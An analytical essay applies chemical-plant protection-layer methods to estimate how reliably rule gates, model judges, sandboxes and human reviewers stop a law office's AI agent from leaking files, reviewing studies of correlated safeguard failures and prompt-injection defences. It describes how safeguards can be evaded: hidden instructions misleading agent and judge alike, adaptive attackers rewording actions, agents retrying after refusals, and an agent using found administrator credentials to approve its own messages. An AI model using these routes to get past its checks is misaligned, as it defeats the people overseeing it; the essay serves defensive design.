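A chemical plant's ordinary control system runs the process and can also catch problems, as the minimum flame in the furnace shows. But engineers do not design it to the standard of a shutdown system, and its failures start many accidents. The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety* (2017, consolidated version) therefore has separate requirements for counting the control system as a protection layer. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the American committee on the standard, reads the 2016 wording aloud on the podcast and explains the purpose of each clause.

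Clause 9.3.2 limits the risk reduction from a control-system layer to "less than or equal to 10". The limit in the first edition was "below 10", so the new wording makes a PFD of exactly 0.1 acceptable. Clause 9.3.4 allows at most one such layer to count in a scenario if the control system is the initiating source, and at most two otherwise. Clause 9.3.5 requires each layer to be independent enough of the initiating source and of any other layer that the claimed reduction still holds.

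In a local agent, the model and the program around it are the ordinary control system. They are also the initiating source when the model writes a wrong address. The rules would then allow at most one layer that runs through the same system, worth a factor of 10 at most. The model's own refusal does not qualify as that layer. In Marszal's furnace example, the minimum-flame function cannot earn credit if it relies on the same faulty flow sensor that caused the low flow. Similarly, if the model has matched the opposing lawyer's address to the client, it relies on the same wrong match when it checks its work. The model's caution may well reduce the number of wrong addresses, but the figure of ten attempts a year already includes that benefit.

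A common remedy is to have a second copy of the model check the first. This closely resembles the standard's hot backup controller, a spare that takes over when the main controller fails. According to a note to clause 9.3.5, the backup is not independent, because the two controllers share components and can share undetected faults. Two copies of one model likewise share everything they learned in training. A different model would be a better judge, but how much better would have to be measured.

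An analyst may give the model some credit as a protection layer when someone else makes the first mistake. For example, if a lawyer types the wrong name and the agent replies that this person represents the other side, the model has caught an error it did not cause. The analyst could credit the model with reducing risk by up to a factor of 10, but only with a record of tests on such errors.

The same rules cast doubt on the mail server. The law office is not bound by IEC 61511, but the reasoning carries over. *IS/IEC 61511-2* allows up to a factor of 10 for automatic systems that nobody designed to the standard, and an ordinary mail server with a list of addresses is such a system. Chambers treats the petrol tank the same way: its automatic high-level trip is independent of the gauge, but gets a PFD of only 0.1 because it does not conform. With the list at 0.1, the office's result becomes

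*10 a year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year*

or one leak in ten years, ten times the target. The cap is harsh on a simple program whose rules one person can read in an afternoon, and good test evidence might justify 0.01. Until the office has that evidence, 0.1 is the more defensible figure. A cheaper way to close the gap may be to cut the number of attempts. If the agent could choose recipients only from the contacts attached to a case, instead of typing addresses freely, ten wrong addresses a year might fall to one.

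Another clause, 8.2.2, limits the failure rate that the calculation can start from. As Marszal explains in an earlier episode of the Kenexis podcast, nobody may assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Hazard teams complain about this limit at nearly every meeting, and Marszal agrees that it is pessimistic for a typical control loop. One reason for the limit is that claiming a lower rate would amount to claiming that the loop is a SIL 1 system without doing the work that SIL 1 requires. Another is that people change ordinary control systems with few formalities and introduce errors when they do. An office that edits its agent's prompt without a formal review is in much the same position. For an agent that sends thousands of messages, once in 11 years would be a very optimistic guess, but the limit still prevents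 an office from entering zero because it has never noticed a misdirected file.

The second edition also requires a security risk assessment, which covers deliberate attacks on the safety system. LOPA handles attacks poorly because its formula assumes that the frequency of failures or attacks is independent of the quality of the safeguards. This is reasonable for a gauge, which does not stick more often because the alarm is weak. But an attacker who finds that hidden instructions work on one office's agent will send more of them. The law-office calculation is therefore more trustworthy for honest mistakes than for attacks.

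### Earlier adaptations to AI

John McDermid and others at the University of York have adapted the hierarchy of controls to AI. The traditional hierarchy, used in workplace safety for decades, ranks measures from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, physical barriers, rules and training, and protective equipment. In the law office, the best measure would be an agent that cannot send mail and leaves drafts for a lawyer. The recipient list is a barrier, while a prompt instruction to check addresses belongs with rules and training, near the bottom.

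This ranking helps an office that has no data, because it directs effort to measures that do not rely on good behaviour. But it contains no miss rates, so the office cannot use it to work out whether a barrier is enough without a second person, or whether the two together meet a target.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called FRIESA-K to calculate a risk score for one path along which a failure spreads through a system. The model multiplies the frequency of the threat by how reachable the system is, how easy it is to exploit, how severe the outcome would be, and how far the damage could spread. It then divides the result by K, the effectiveness of the controls. Anything that makes an attack more likely or worse is in the numerator, while anything that makes it harder or speeds recovery is part of K, so that no factor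 counts twice.

K is the most relevant part for a protection-layer analysis. Karim and colleagues define it as the chance of catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by the chance with them, so it closely resembles the risk reduction factor. They calculate K with a Markov model, in which the system moves at given rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. Better detection or faster containment changes these rates and therefore K.

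They try the method on a warehouse robot and on a bank's agent that processes loan documents. For the robot, K is 1.527, and the chance of catastrophe with the controls in place is 0.506, which implies about 0.77 without them. For the bank's agent, K is 1.339, and the chance falls from about 0.30 to 0.223. In LOPA terms, these are very weak safeguards, with PFDs of about 0.65 and 0.75. An ordinary layer with a PFD of 0.1 would have a K of 10.

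But these figures describe example settings, not a real robot or bank. The Markov model uses default rates, and the final risk scores (about 2.6 million and 970,000) have no unit, so they are useful only for comparison. Both examples also cover a window of 0.75 seconds, which suits a robot that has to brake but is an odd choice for a loan application. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this short window reduces their separate penalty for poor record-keeping to almost nothing.

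Karim and colleagues let an analyst multiply the effects of several controls only where those effects are roughly independent, and require a joint model where controls overlap. But they do not supply the measurements such a model would need, and they treat the factors in the numerator as independent of one another. FRIESA-K is more detailed than LOPA, but it gives the law office more values to fill in, which is a disadvantage when most of them are guesses.

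### How often agents start trouble

The least certain number in the law-office calculation is the ten attempts a year. Chemical companies keep tables of how often pumps stop and gauges stick, whereas developers of AI models publish the share of test scenarios in which a model misbehaves.

Suppose a developer deliberately weakens the isolation of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tests two models in it. The newer model uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3 percent of scenarios, and the older one does so in 40 percent.

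Neither figure is a yearly rate. Chambers shows how to calculate one, using the operators who open the wrong valve. They make the mistake once in 200 fillings, a probability of 0.005, and fill tanks 50 times a year, which gives 0.25 mistakes a year. The calculation works because every filling offers the same opportunity for the mistake. For an agent, the analyst needs to know how many times a year the agent meets a situation like those in the test.

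Suppose the office gives its agent 2,000 tasks a year. If every task were like the developer's scenarios, 3 percent would mean 60 incidents a year and 40 percent would mean 800. But testers design scenarios to elicit misbehavior, and most office work involves no stray passwords. If only one task in a thousand involved one, the rates would be about 0.06 and 0.8 incidents a year. This assumption changes the answer a thousandfold, as much as both of the office's safeguards together, and the percentages don't show how often such opportunities arise. They also measure a different fault, since a model that never touches a stray password may still mix up two clients called Wong.

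The percentages are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. In the imagined test, the newer model's rate is lower by a factor of about 13, a larger reduction than a second person who catches nine errors in ten would provide. Changing models could just as easily raise the rate by that much. An office that changes its model has changed the initiating frequency and should redo the calculation, even if its safeguards are unchanged.

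The office can estimate its initiating rate better from its own blocked messages than from laboratory data. Each time the mail server refuses an address or the second person rejects a message, somebody can note whether the agent was about to send a file to the wrong place. After a few months, the office would know whether ten a year is roughly right, though the count would leave out any errors that both safeguards missed. The count contains no client names, so the office could share it with other firms.

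## Measurements of whether safeguards fail together

The office's count of blocked messages leaves out the errors that both safeguards miss, which are the ones that become leaks. The calculation put these at one wrong address in a thousand, by multiplying the list's miss rate of 0.01 by the second person's 0.1. That is correct only if the second person does no worse than usual on the wrong addresses that the list lets through. The second person may miss more of these, because they belong to people the office writes to regularly, and it is easy to approve a familiar name without thinking.

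### The joint failure formula

If two layers miss a dangerous action with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same one is

*joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the ordinary LOPA product. In the second term, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if one layer is especially good at catching what the other lets through. The formula is exact for two layers that each either catch an action or miss it.

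Suppose ρ is 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation. The law office's joint miss rate becomes

*0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004*

With ten wrong addresses a year, the office now leaks 0.04 files a year, or one every 25 years, which is four times the target. The second person is missing 40 percent of the wrong addresses that get past the list, instead of 10 percent. This would not be visible in the person's overall record, because their average miss rate is still one in ten.

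At these miss rates, ρ cannot go above about 0.30. At that value, the second person misses everything the list misses, so the joint miss rate is 0.01, the same as for the list alone. The second layer therefore adds no protection, even at a correlation that sounds moderate.

Correlation also increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good. With ρ at 0.1, two layers that each miss 10 percent have a joint miss rate of 0.019, about twice the 0.01 expected if they were independent. Two layers that each miss 1 percent have a joint rate of 0.0011, about eleven times the independent rate of 0.0001. An office that cut both layers' miss rates from 10 percent to 1 percent would therefore reduce leaks about seventeenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the layers were independent.

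### The beta factor

Process engineers usually use a simpler number, the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures whose cause also affects an identical component. If a valve fails at a rate λ, βλ is the rate of shared failures and (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect that valve alone. For two identical layers with a small miss rate, β is almost equal to ρ. It suits two matching valves better than a list and a person, which have different miss rates and fail in different ways.

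IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β, on matters such as physical separation, staff training and diversity of design. The answers give a value between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and estimated values from 11 percent for relief valves to 20 percent for fire dampers. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent.

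Even with good records, estimates of β depend on the counting method. The reviewers found 54 hidden failures of level transmitters, 13 of which came from three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Three defensible formulas give β values of 24, 18 and 13 percent from these figures. The reviewers also counted simultaneous failures in separate systems, which can overstate β for any particular pair.

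In one case from the same review, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew power from the same hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul of that unit had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure instead of including it in β. If the agent and its safeguards all run on the law office's server, that server should also be treated as a separate source of failure.

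### What layers on one machine can share

Suppose the office has a rule gate, a model judge and an approval screen, all on the agent's own server. These three safeguards have at least six things in common.

| Shared part | How it can defeat two layers together |
|---|---|
| The model | A judge built on the agent's model may accept the same wrong match between a client and an address |
| The input text | A hidden instruction in an e-mail can mislead the agent and then the judge that reads the same e-mail |
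| The operating system | A crash, or a command with administrator rights, can stop the gate and the judge at once |
| Credentials | An agent that finds the administrator's password can edit the gate's list and approve its own messages |
| The owner | One person writes the list, instructs the judge and approves messages, and may be wrong about who is on which side |
| The update channel | One faulty update can change the gate and the judge on the same night |

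Separate machines, separate passwords and updates a week apart would deal with much of this at little cost. The model and the input text are harder to separate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI models that write software may share with the models that check it: training data, the base model, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the requirement they check against. Buying the judge from another vendor changes only some of these, since vendors train on much of the same public text. Ghanem adds that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. Two companies could meet all three conditions while licensing the same model.

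Two layers can also fail together without sharing anything, because some cases are hard for everyone. Imagine that half of the agent's wrong addresses are easy to spot, such as an unknown address at a free mail service, and half are hard, such as the wrong one of two clients called Wong. Each of two safeguards misses 1 percent of the easy cases and 19 percent of the hard ones, so each misses 10 percent overall. Within each group they fail independently. Their joint miss rate is

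*½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² ≈ 0.018*

which is almost twice the 0.01 that multiplication predicts, and corresponds to a ρ of 0.09. This is the idea behind a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Ghanem extends to AI. Putting the safeguards on separate machines would not help at all with this problem. A safeguard with different blind spots would.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers debated independence long before AI models were used as judges. In N-version programming, a method proposed for critical systems, several teams write the same program separately. The programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, the vote should be far more reliable than any one of them.

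In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

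Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Based on the published statistics, this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

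Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result held for one fairly small problem and that a system with more versions might still be reliable enough. Some advocates of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused these critics of making inaccurate statements.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

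That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ten because of one program, which failed 10,469 times. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that this program accounts for most of the 115. Without it, the ratio would be above ten. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures to compare, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures come from one geometric check in the specification, which is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would hold them. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages.

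Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, mainly because two decent programs outvote a bad one. It could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful even though the programs do not fail independently, which seems right.

The experiment is directly relevant to an office that asks two coding agents to each write a gate from the same rule. If the rule says that files may go only to "people involved in the case", both programs may well count the opposing lawyer as involved. A second implementation protects against coding errors, but much less against a rule that is easy to misread.

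### A rule gate and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the safeguards of a local agent. The study uses 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block, 379 as harmless and 180 as deserving a warning. A rule gate and four model judges each gave a verdict on every action. The gate has 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the judges are GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude.

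Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rule gate missed 13.4 percent and Claude Opus missed 10.5 percent. Both missed the same 7 actions, or 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Claude Haiku also missed 10.5 percent, but Haiku and Opus both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent errors. On these actions, adding Haiku to Opus as a second judge halved the misses, while adding the rule gate to Opus cut them by a factor of about eight.

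To compare pairs whose members differ in quality, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each as good as the pair's average member, that would let the same share through:

*equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)*

The average here is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two rates. If two layers each miss 10 percent and together miss 1 percent, they count as two layers. If together they miss 5 percent, they count as ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.1, or 1.3 layers. Haiku and Opus count as 1.32 layers, and the rule gate and Opus count as 2.06.

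Two layers that overlap as completely as possible score exactly 1 if they are equally good and somewhat more if they are not, so Yang reports each pair's lowest possible score beside its actual score. A high score does not mean that a pair is effective, since two independent layers that each miss half of everything still count as two layers.

Results also depend on what counts as a miss. Besides allowing or blocking an action, a judge could return "review", which passes the decision to a person. A review is a catch under Yang's primary count and a miss under the strict count. GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4 percent on the primary count and 9.8 percent on the strict one. It is by far the best judge on the primary count but an ordinary one on the strict count.

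The primary count is reasonable for an office where somebody is there to review. For an agent that works while its owner sleeps, an action sent for review counts as caught if the program holds it until morning, but as missed if the program lets it through unreviewed after ten minutes.

The gate paired with a judge is worth more layers than two judges under either count. Under the strict count, any two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the gate and any one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to see whether another vendor's model would be more independent. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than two Claude models. On this evidence, an office that pays for judges from two vendors to gain independence would be wasting much of the money.

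A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang gave the rule gate an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which cut its misses by a fifth on the strict count but caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that the judges had let through. An office choosing a new safeguard should therefore test it on the actions that its present ones miss.

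The results do not prove that the gate and the judge fail independently. Yang also wrote the rule gate, tuned it on one of the three sets of actions, and added rules after seeing failures on another. Those two sets supply 473 of the 560 dangerous actions. On the third, which covers cloud and database work that the standard rules do not target, the gate missed 46 of 87. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, it missed 431, and the overlap between its misses and the judges' was only about midway between complete overlap and the level expected from independence.

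Yang acknowledges that the study detected no correlation between the gate and the judges but did not establish independence. For the gate and GPT-5.5, the odds that the gate misses an action could be anywhere from a third to ten times as high when the judge misses it as when the judge catches it. On the primary count, that pair missed only two actions together, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

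Yang's study also didn't test an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who watches what gets blocked and changes tactics. Its dangerous actions were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker could word an action to match none of the 174 rules, and would then have only the judge to fool. The figure of two layers applies to ordinary cases like those in the test. The office should assume less protection than that against an attack through a hidden instruction.

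### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapt. They put the safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a separate guard model, filters on the wording of the prompt, and probes that read the model's internal activity. The models were chatbots without tools, so the figures do not apply to a local agent. The study is still useful because it separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

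Three quantities measure how safeguards fail together. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when somebody attacks each one separately. The second is whether both safeguards fail on the same message, which is the quantity the joint failure formula needs. The first does not establish the second, because the attacker can word a request differently for each safeguard. The third is how much gets through the whole stack when somebody attacks it as a unit. This can differ from the formula's prediction because one layer may change the text that the next one receives.

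For the first quantity, pairs of safeguards on Vicuna had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model several times without any safeguard, and the successes of pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so the correlations are not clear evidence of a serious weakness shared by the safeguards.

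The safeguards seem to fail together largely because some requests are harder to defend against than others. Vicuna readily answers some harmful requests and almost never answers others, so any two weak safeguards will seem to fail on the same ones. Adjusting for how readily the model answered each request without safeguards removed 71 percent of the association between safeguards on Vicuna and 34 percent on Llama 2, which refuses much more. Without the runs on the unprotected models, the researchers might have attributed to the safeguards a pattern that came largely from the model and the list of requests.

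On the same 800 prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two more blocked only a handful. An office that calculates the correlation without checking how often each layer acts could mistake two inactive safeguards for two that share a flaw.

The combined safeguards blocked fewer harmful requests than predicted from testing each safeguard separately. With six safeguards on Vicuna and no guard model, 57 percent of the harmful requests succeeded, compared with a predicted 47 percent. The best single safeguard let through 65 percent. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

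All seven safeguards together let through 2 percent and the guard model alone let through 3 percent, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. The full stack also refused 83 percent of a set of harmless requests, more than the 60 percent expected from testing the parts separately and enough that few offices would leave it switched on for long.

### From test sets to an office's own agent

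None of these experiments tested the pair of safeguards in the law-office calculation, a recipient list and a second person who checks messages. The office could run its own test with 50 messages to wrong addresses that are on the list and 50 to wrong addresses that are not. It would turn off delivery for these messages, bypass the list, and mix them into the second person's ordinary queue over several months. If the person misses about five in each group, multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates gives roughly the right joint miss rate. If the person misses five of the unlisted addresses and twenty of the listed ones, the joint miss rate is close to the 0.004 calculated above.

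Test results also depend on who makes the mistakes. The dangerous actions in Yang's test were written for it, whereas a safeguard in the office has to catch the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted errors. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio of 3 means that a test with planted errors understates the checker's miss rate by a factor of three.

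The ratio often appears to be above 1. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports that its best guardrail judged 79.9 percent of single actions correctly but did much worse on actions from runs with added hazards. The paper's explanation is that what misleads the agent also tends to mislead the guardrail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites an experiment in which three AI agents sorted cases together. All three were wrong at the same time 3.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent, and more than half of the errors occurred when the agents agreed. Agreement between the agent and its judge is therefore weak evidence that a message is safe.

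The software experiments also tested only the safeguards' decisions, not the systems the safeguards run on. None of the experiments included a full server disk, a stolen administrator password or a faulty update partway through. No one has measured how often safeguards fail together because they share an operating system, credentials, an owner or an update channel, and applying the 11 to 20 percent from Norwegian valves and detectors would be a guess. It is better to keep these parts separate for each safeguard than to estimate the risk of sharing them.

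An office that keeps a judge's weights on its own disk knows which model it tested, and the model stays the same until somebody replaces it. In this respect, a local agent is easier to measure than a hosted one. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. A local judge's results can still shift if the office changes the judge's instructions or how it presents cases. When Yang repeated the test on pinned versions under different conditions, the recorded version of one judge raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, up from 6.

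### Repeated attempts

All the miss rates so far are for a single attempt, but an agent that meets a refusal may try again in another way. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

An agent can make 100 attempts to get past a safety layer in a few minutes. If the layer misses 1 percent of attempts, the agent has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Adding a second layer still leaves a 10 percent chance if the joint miss rate is 0.1 percent, and a 33 percent chance if it is 0.4 percent.

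The formula can be wrong because real attempts are not fully independent. It is too pessimistic if an agent repeats an identical call to a rule gate, since the repeat achieves nothing. But an agent seldom repeats itself exactly, and the formula can be too optimistic if each refusal includes the rule that the message broke, since the agent's variations can then do better than chance.

The remedy is to lock the gate after a block, so that nothing more can be sent until a person has looked at what happened. The agent then gets one attempt per incident, and the chance of a leak stays at 1 percent. If the gate locks only after the third block, the agent gets three attempts and the chance is about 3 percent. Like the gate, the lock has to cover every route out of the office and be out of the agent's reach.

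Locking makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one now stops the agent's work. In Yang's main test, the three Claude judges wrongly blocked or questioned between 1 and 5 percent of the harmless actions. For an office that sends 5,000 files a year, that would mean between 50 and 250 stoppages, or from one a week to one every working day. Some of Yang's harmless actions were deliberately hard, so ordinary mail might cause fewer. The office can probably tolerate one stoppage a week, but if there is one a day, somebody will soon start resetting the lock without reading the message. It is therefore better to put the lock on a simple rule gate with few false alarms than on a judge that is more prone to them. The judge's refusals could hold back a single message and leave the rest of the agent's work running.

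## Tests of isolation and fixed rules

Isolation limits what the agent's programs can reach, using checks in parts of the system that the agent cannot change. Fixed rules limit what the agent does with the access it still has. Isolation can also stop the agent from bypassing these rules or tampering with the mechanism that enforces them. Most published tests measure how well these safeguards stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The tests are less useful for judging how well the safeguards prevent honest mistakes, such as using a wrong address.

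### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The simplest form of isolation is a separate user account for the agent. Whenever a program tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the file's permissions and blocks the program if its account lacks access. The law office could set up one account per case, so that an agent working for one client could not open another client's files. This would stop the agent from attaching a file from the wrong case, but not from sending the right file to the wrong person, because file permissions do not control where a file is sent once it has been opened.

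An administrator can override ordinary permissions, and so can an agent that obtains an administrator's rights. *Every layer counts* (2026), an article by the software company Red Hat, describes two stricter controls in the Linux kernel. SELinux restricts a program regardless of which account runs it. Landlock confines a program to listed folders, and even an administrator cannot loosen this restriction while the program runs.

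A container gives the agent its own view of files, running programs and network connections, but still uses the host machine's kernel. Red Hat warns that default settings are often too loose. They may let an agent run any program and delete files it shouldn't touch. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, gives each group of containers an access token that most agents never need and that an intruder could use to spread. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by running its own kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine reaches only a disposable system.

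In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler relies on the sandbox built into macOS rather than containers or virtual machines, because virtual machines use memory that a local model also needs. The agent starts with access to little more than the model and one working folder. Winkler then tests whether it can reach the network or read and write outside that folder. Every tool Winkler considered had a security or design problem at the time.

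The table lists these mechanisms alongside those that control the agent's messages and tool calls.

| Mechanism | What it reads | What enforces it | Result if it fails | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The program's account and the file's permissions | The kernel | The agent can open or change other files | The kernel |
| Container | Requests for files, programs and connections | The host's kernel | The agent reaches the host machine | The kernel |
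| Virtual machine | Use of the simulated hardware | The program that runs the virtual machine | The agent reaches the host machine | The physical machine and any shared folders |
| Network allow-list | The destination, sometimes also the program | A firewall or proxy | The agent can contact anyone | The host machine, unless the list is on another device |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | The permissions and expiry time | The service that receives it | The agent can do whatever the credential allows | The credential, unless another program holds it |
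| Rule gate | The tool's name and the details of the call | A program between the model and its tools | The call goes through | Often the same server |

Accounts, containers and Landlock all depend on the host's kernel. One kernel flaw could defeat all three, so they are not three independent layers. A virtual machine adds a second kernel, and a firewall on the office's router runs on a separate device.

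### Network rules that had no effect

An agent opens network connections through its tools, not its model's weights, so an office can let the agent reach the model over a local connection and put the tools on a network with no outside access. If the tools need a few websites, a proxy can forward requests to listed sites while a firewall blocks everything else. This stops the agent from following a hidden instruction to upload a file to an unlisted site, or from contacting an unlisted web address that the model made up.

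InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide from November 2026, tried several such setups on Linux machines with a stand-in for the agent. Two failed without warning. The first used systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux machines. According to Linux Audit, one of its settings should restrict a service to communicating within its own machine. When the guide applied network restrictions to services run by an ordinary user, all the traffic still went through. This is probably because, as ArchWiki explains, systemd cannot properly sandbox such services, since doing so could let users gain extra privileges. Services that the system starts under a user's account do not have this limitation.

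InsiderLLM's other failure was a firewall rule that should have affected only the agent's account but also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. In the law office, a fault like this might lead an annoyed colleague to switch the firewall off.

A filter can also be inactive without letting anything out. According to the documentation for agent-sandbox's *network filter*, its first version was "inert in practice" because the default settings silently fell back to a stricter mode. The next version starts filtering with the same settings, so a test of the first version does not show what the machine allows after the upgrade.

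An untested setting can easily dominate the layer's PFD. If *q* is the chance that the setting never worked and *p* is the miss rate when it does work, the combined figure is

*PFD = q + (1 − q)p*

Suppose one such filter setting in twenty has no effect and a working one misses one attempt in a thousand. The chance that an attempt gets through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is about fifty times the chance with a working filter. The one in twenty is made up, and nobody seems to know the real share. An analyst should therefore give the layer no credit until somebody has tested it.

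The test has to run from the agent's tools, under the agent's account. A forbidden site should fail to load and a listed site should load, since otherwise the forbidden site may have been offline. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator’s Private Network?* (2026) promises that requests to the model cannot reach outside services "even in the event of misconfiguration". An office should run the same test on that product, because misconfiguration defeated InsiderLLM's first setup.

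### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent needs passwords or access tokens to use the office's mail server and document store. A narrow token permits only certain actions, such as reading one client's folder, and a short-lived one expires within minutes or hours. The service that receives the token checks it, so the agent cannot bypass these limits by editing files on its own machine. The limits fail if somebody issues a broad token to save time.

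OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that Red Hat plans to add to its products, keeps the credentials for the model service out of the agent's reach. The agent sends requests without credentials, and a supervising program adds them before forwarding the requests. The agent therefore cannot leak the credentials, but it can still misuse whatever the supervisor does on its behalf. OpenShell can also set different network rules for different programs, so a download tool that the agent starts cannot use the connections allowed for the agent's main program.

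Identity checks have a similar limit. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves an agent's actions. The gateway can't use identity to tell an injected instruction from the user's request, because both arrive through the same agent and carry the same identity. On a set of banking tasks, a list of known payees therefore did all the blocking. Both models tested already resisted the attacks without help, so the list's main measurable effect was to block a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced task completion from 100 to 80 percent.

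### Rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a simple language for rule gates. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger could be a payment, the condition an amount above $1,000, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. Such rules are easy to read, but someone has to think of every action that needs one.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the opposite default, which blocks any call that no rule allows. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for that task alone. If a lawyer asks for a reply to a client's letter, the first rules might permit only a search for the letter. Once the agent has read the letter, the model can propose more permissions. A separate logic-solving program determines exactly whether a proposed change would allow any new action. Changes that only remove permissions take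 effect automatically, but any change that adds one needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, with attack instructions planted in what the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even with every added permission approved automatically. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules, and only 6 percent of changes needed approval. However, when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it cannot control tools built into the agent's program.

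*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) derives the rules from a written policy instead of from each request. A model with 26 billion parameters, small enough to run on the user's own premises, turns the policy into candidate rules, which an ordinary program then checks and repairs. After that, the gate needs no model and takes about three microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with the same small model acting as the agent. On the banking tasks, they also ran Progent and a simple tool list for comparison. With the tool list, a model chooses which tools a task needs before the agent starts.

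| Safeguard and tasks | Successful attacks, before → after | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list, banking | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% |
| Progent, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
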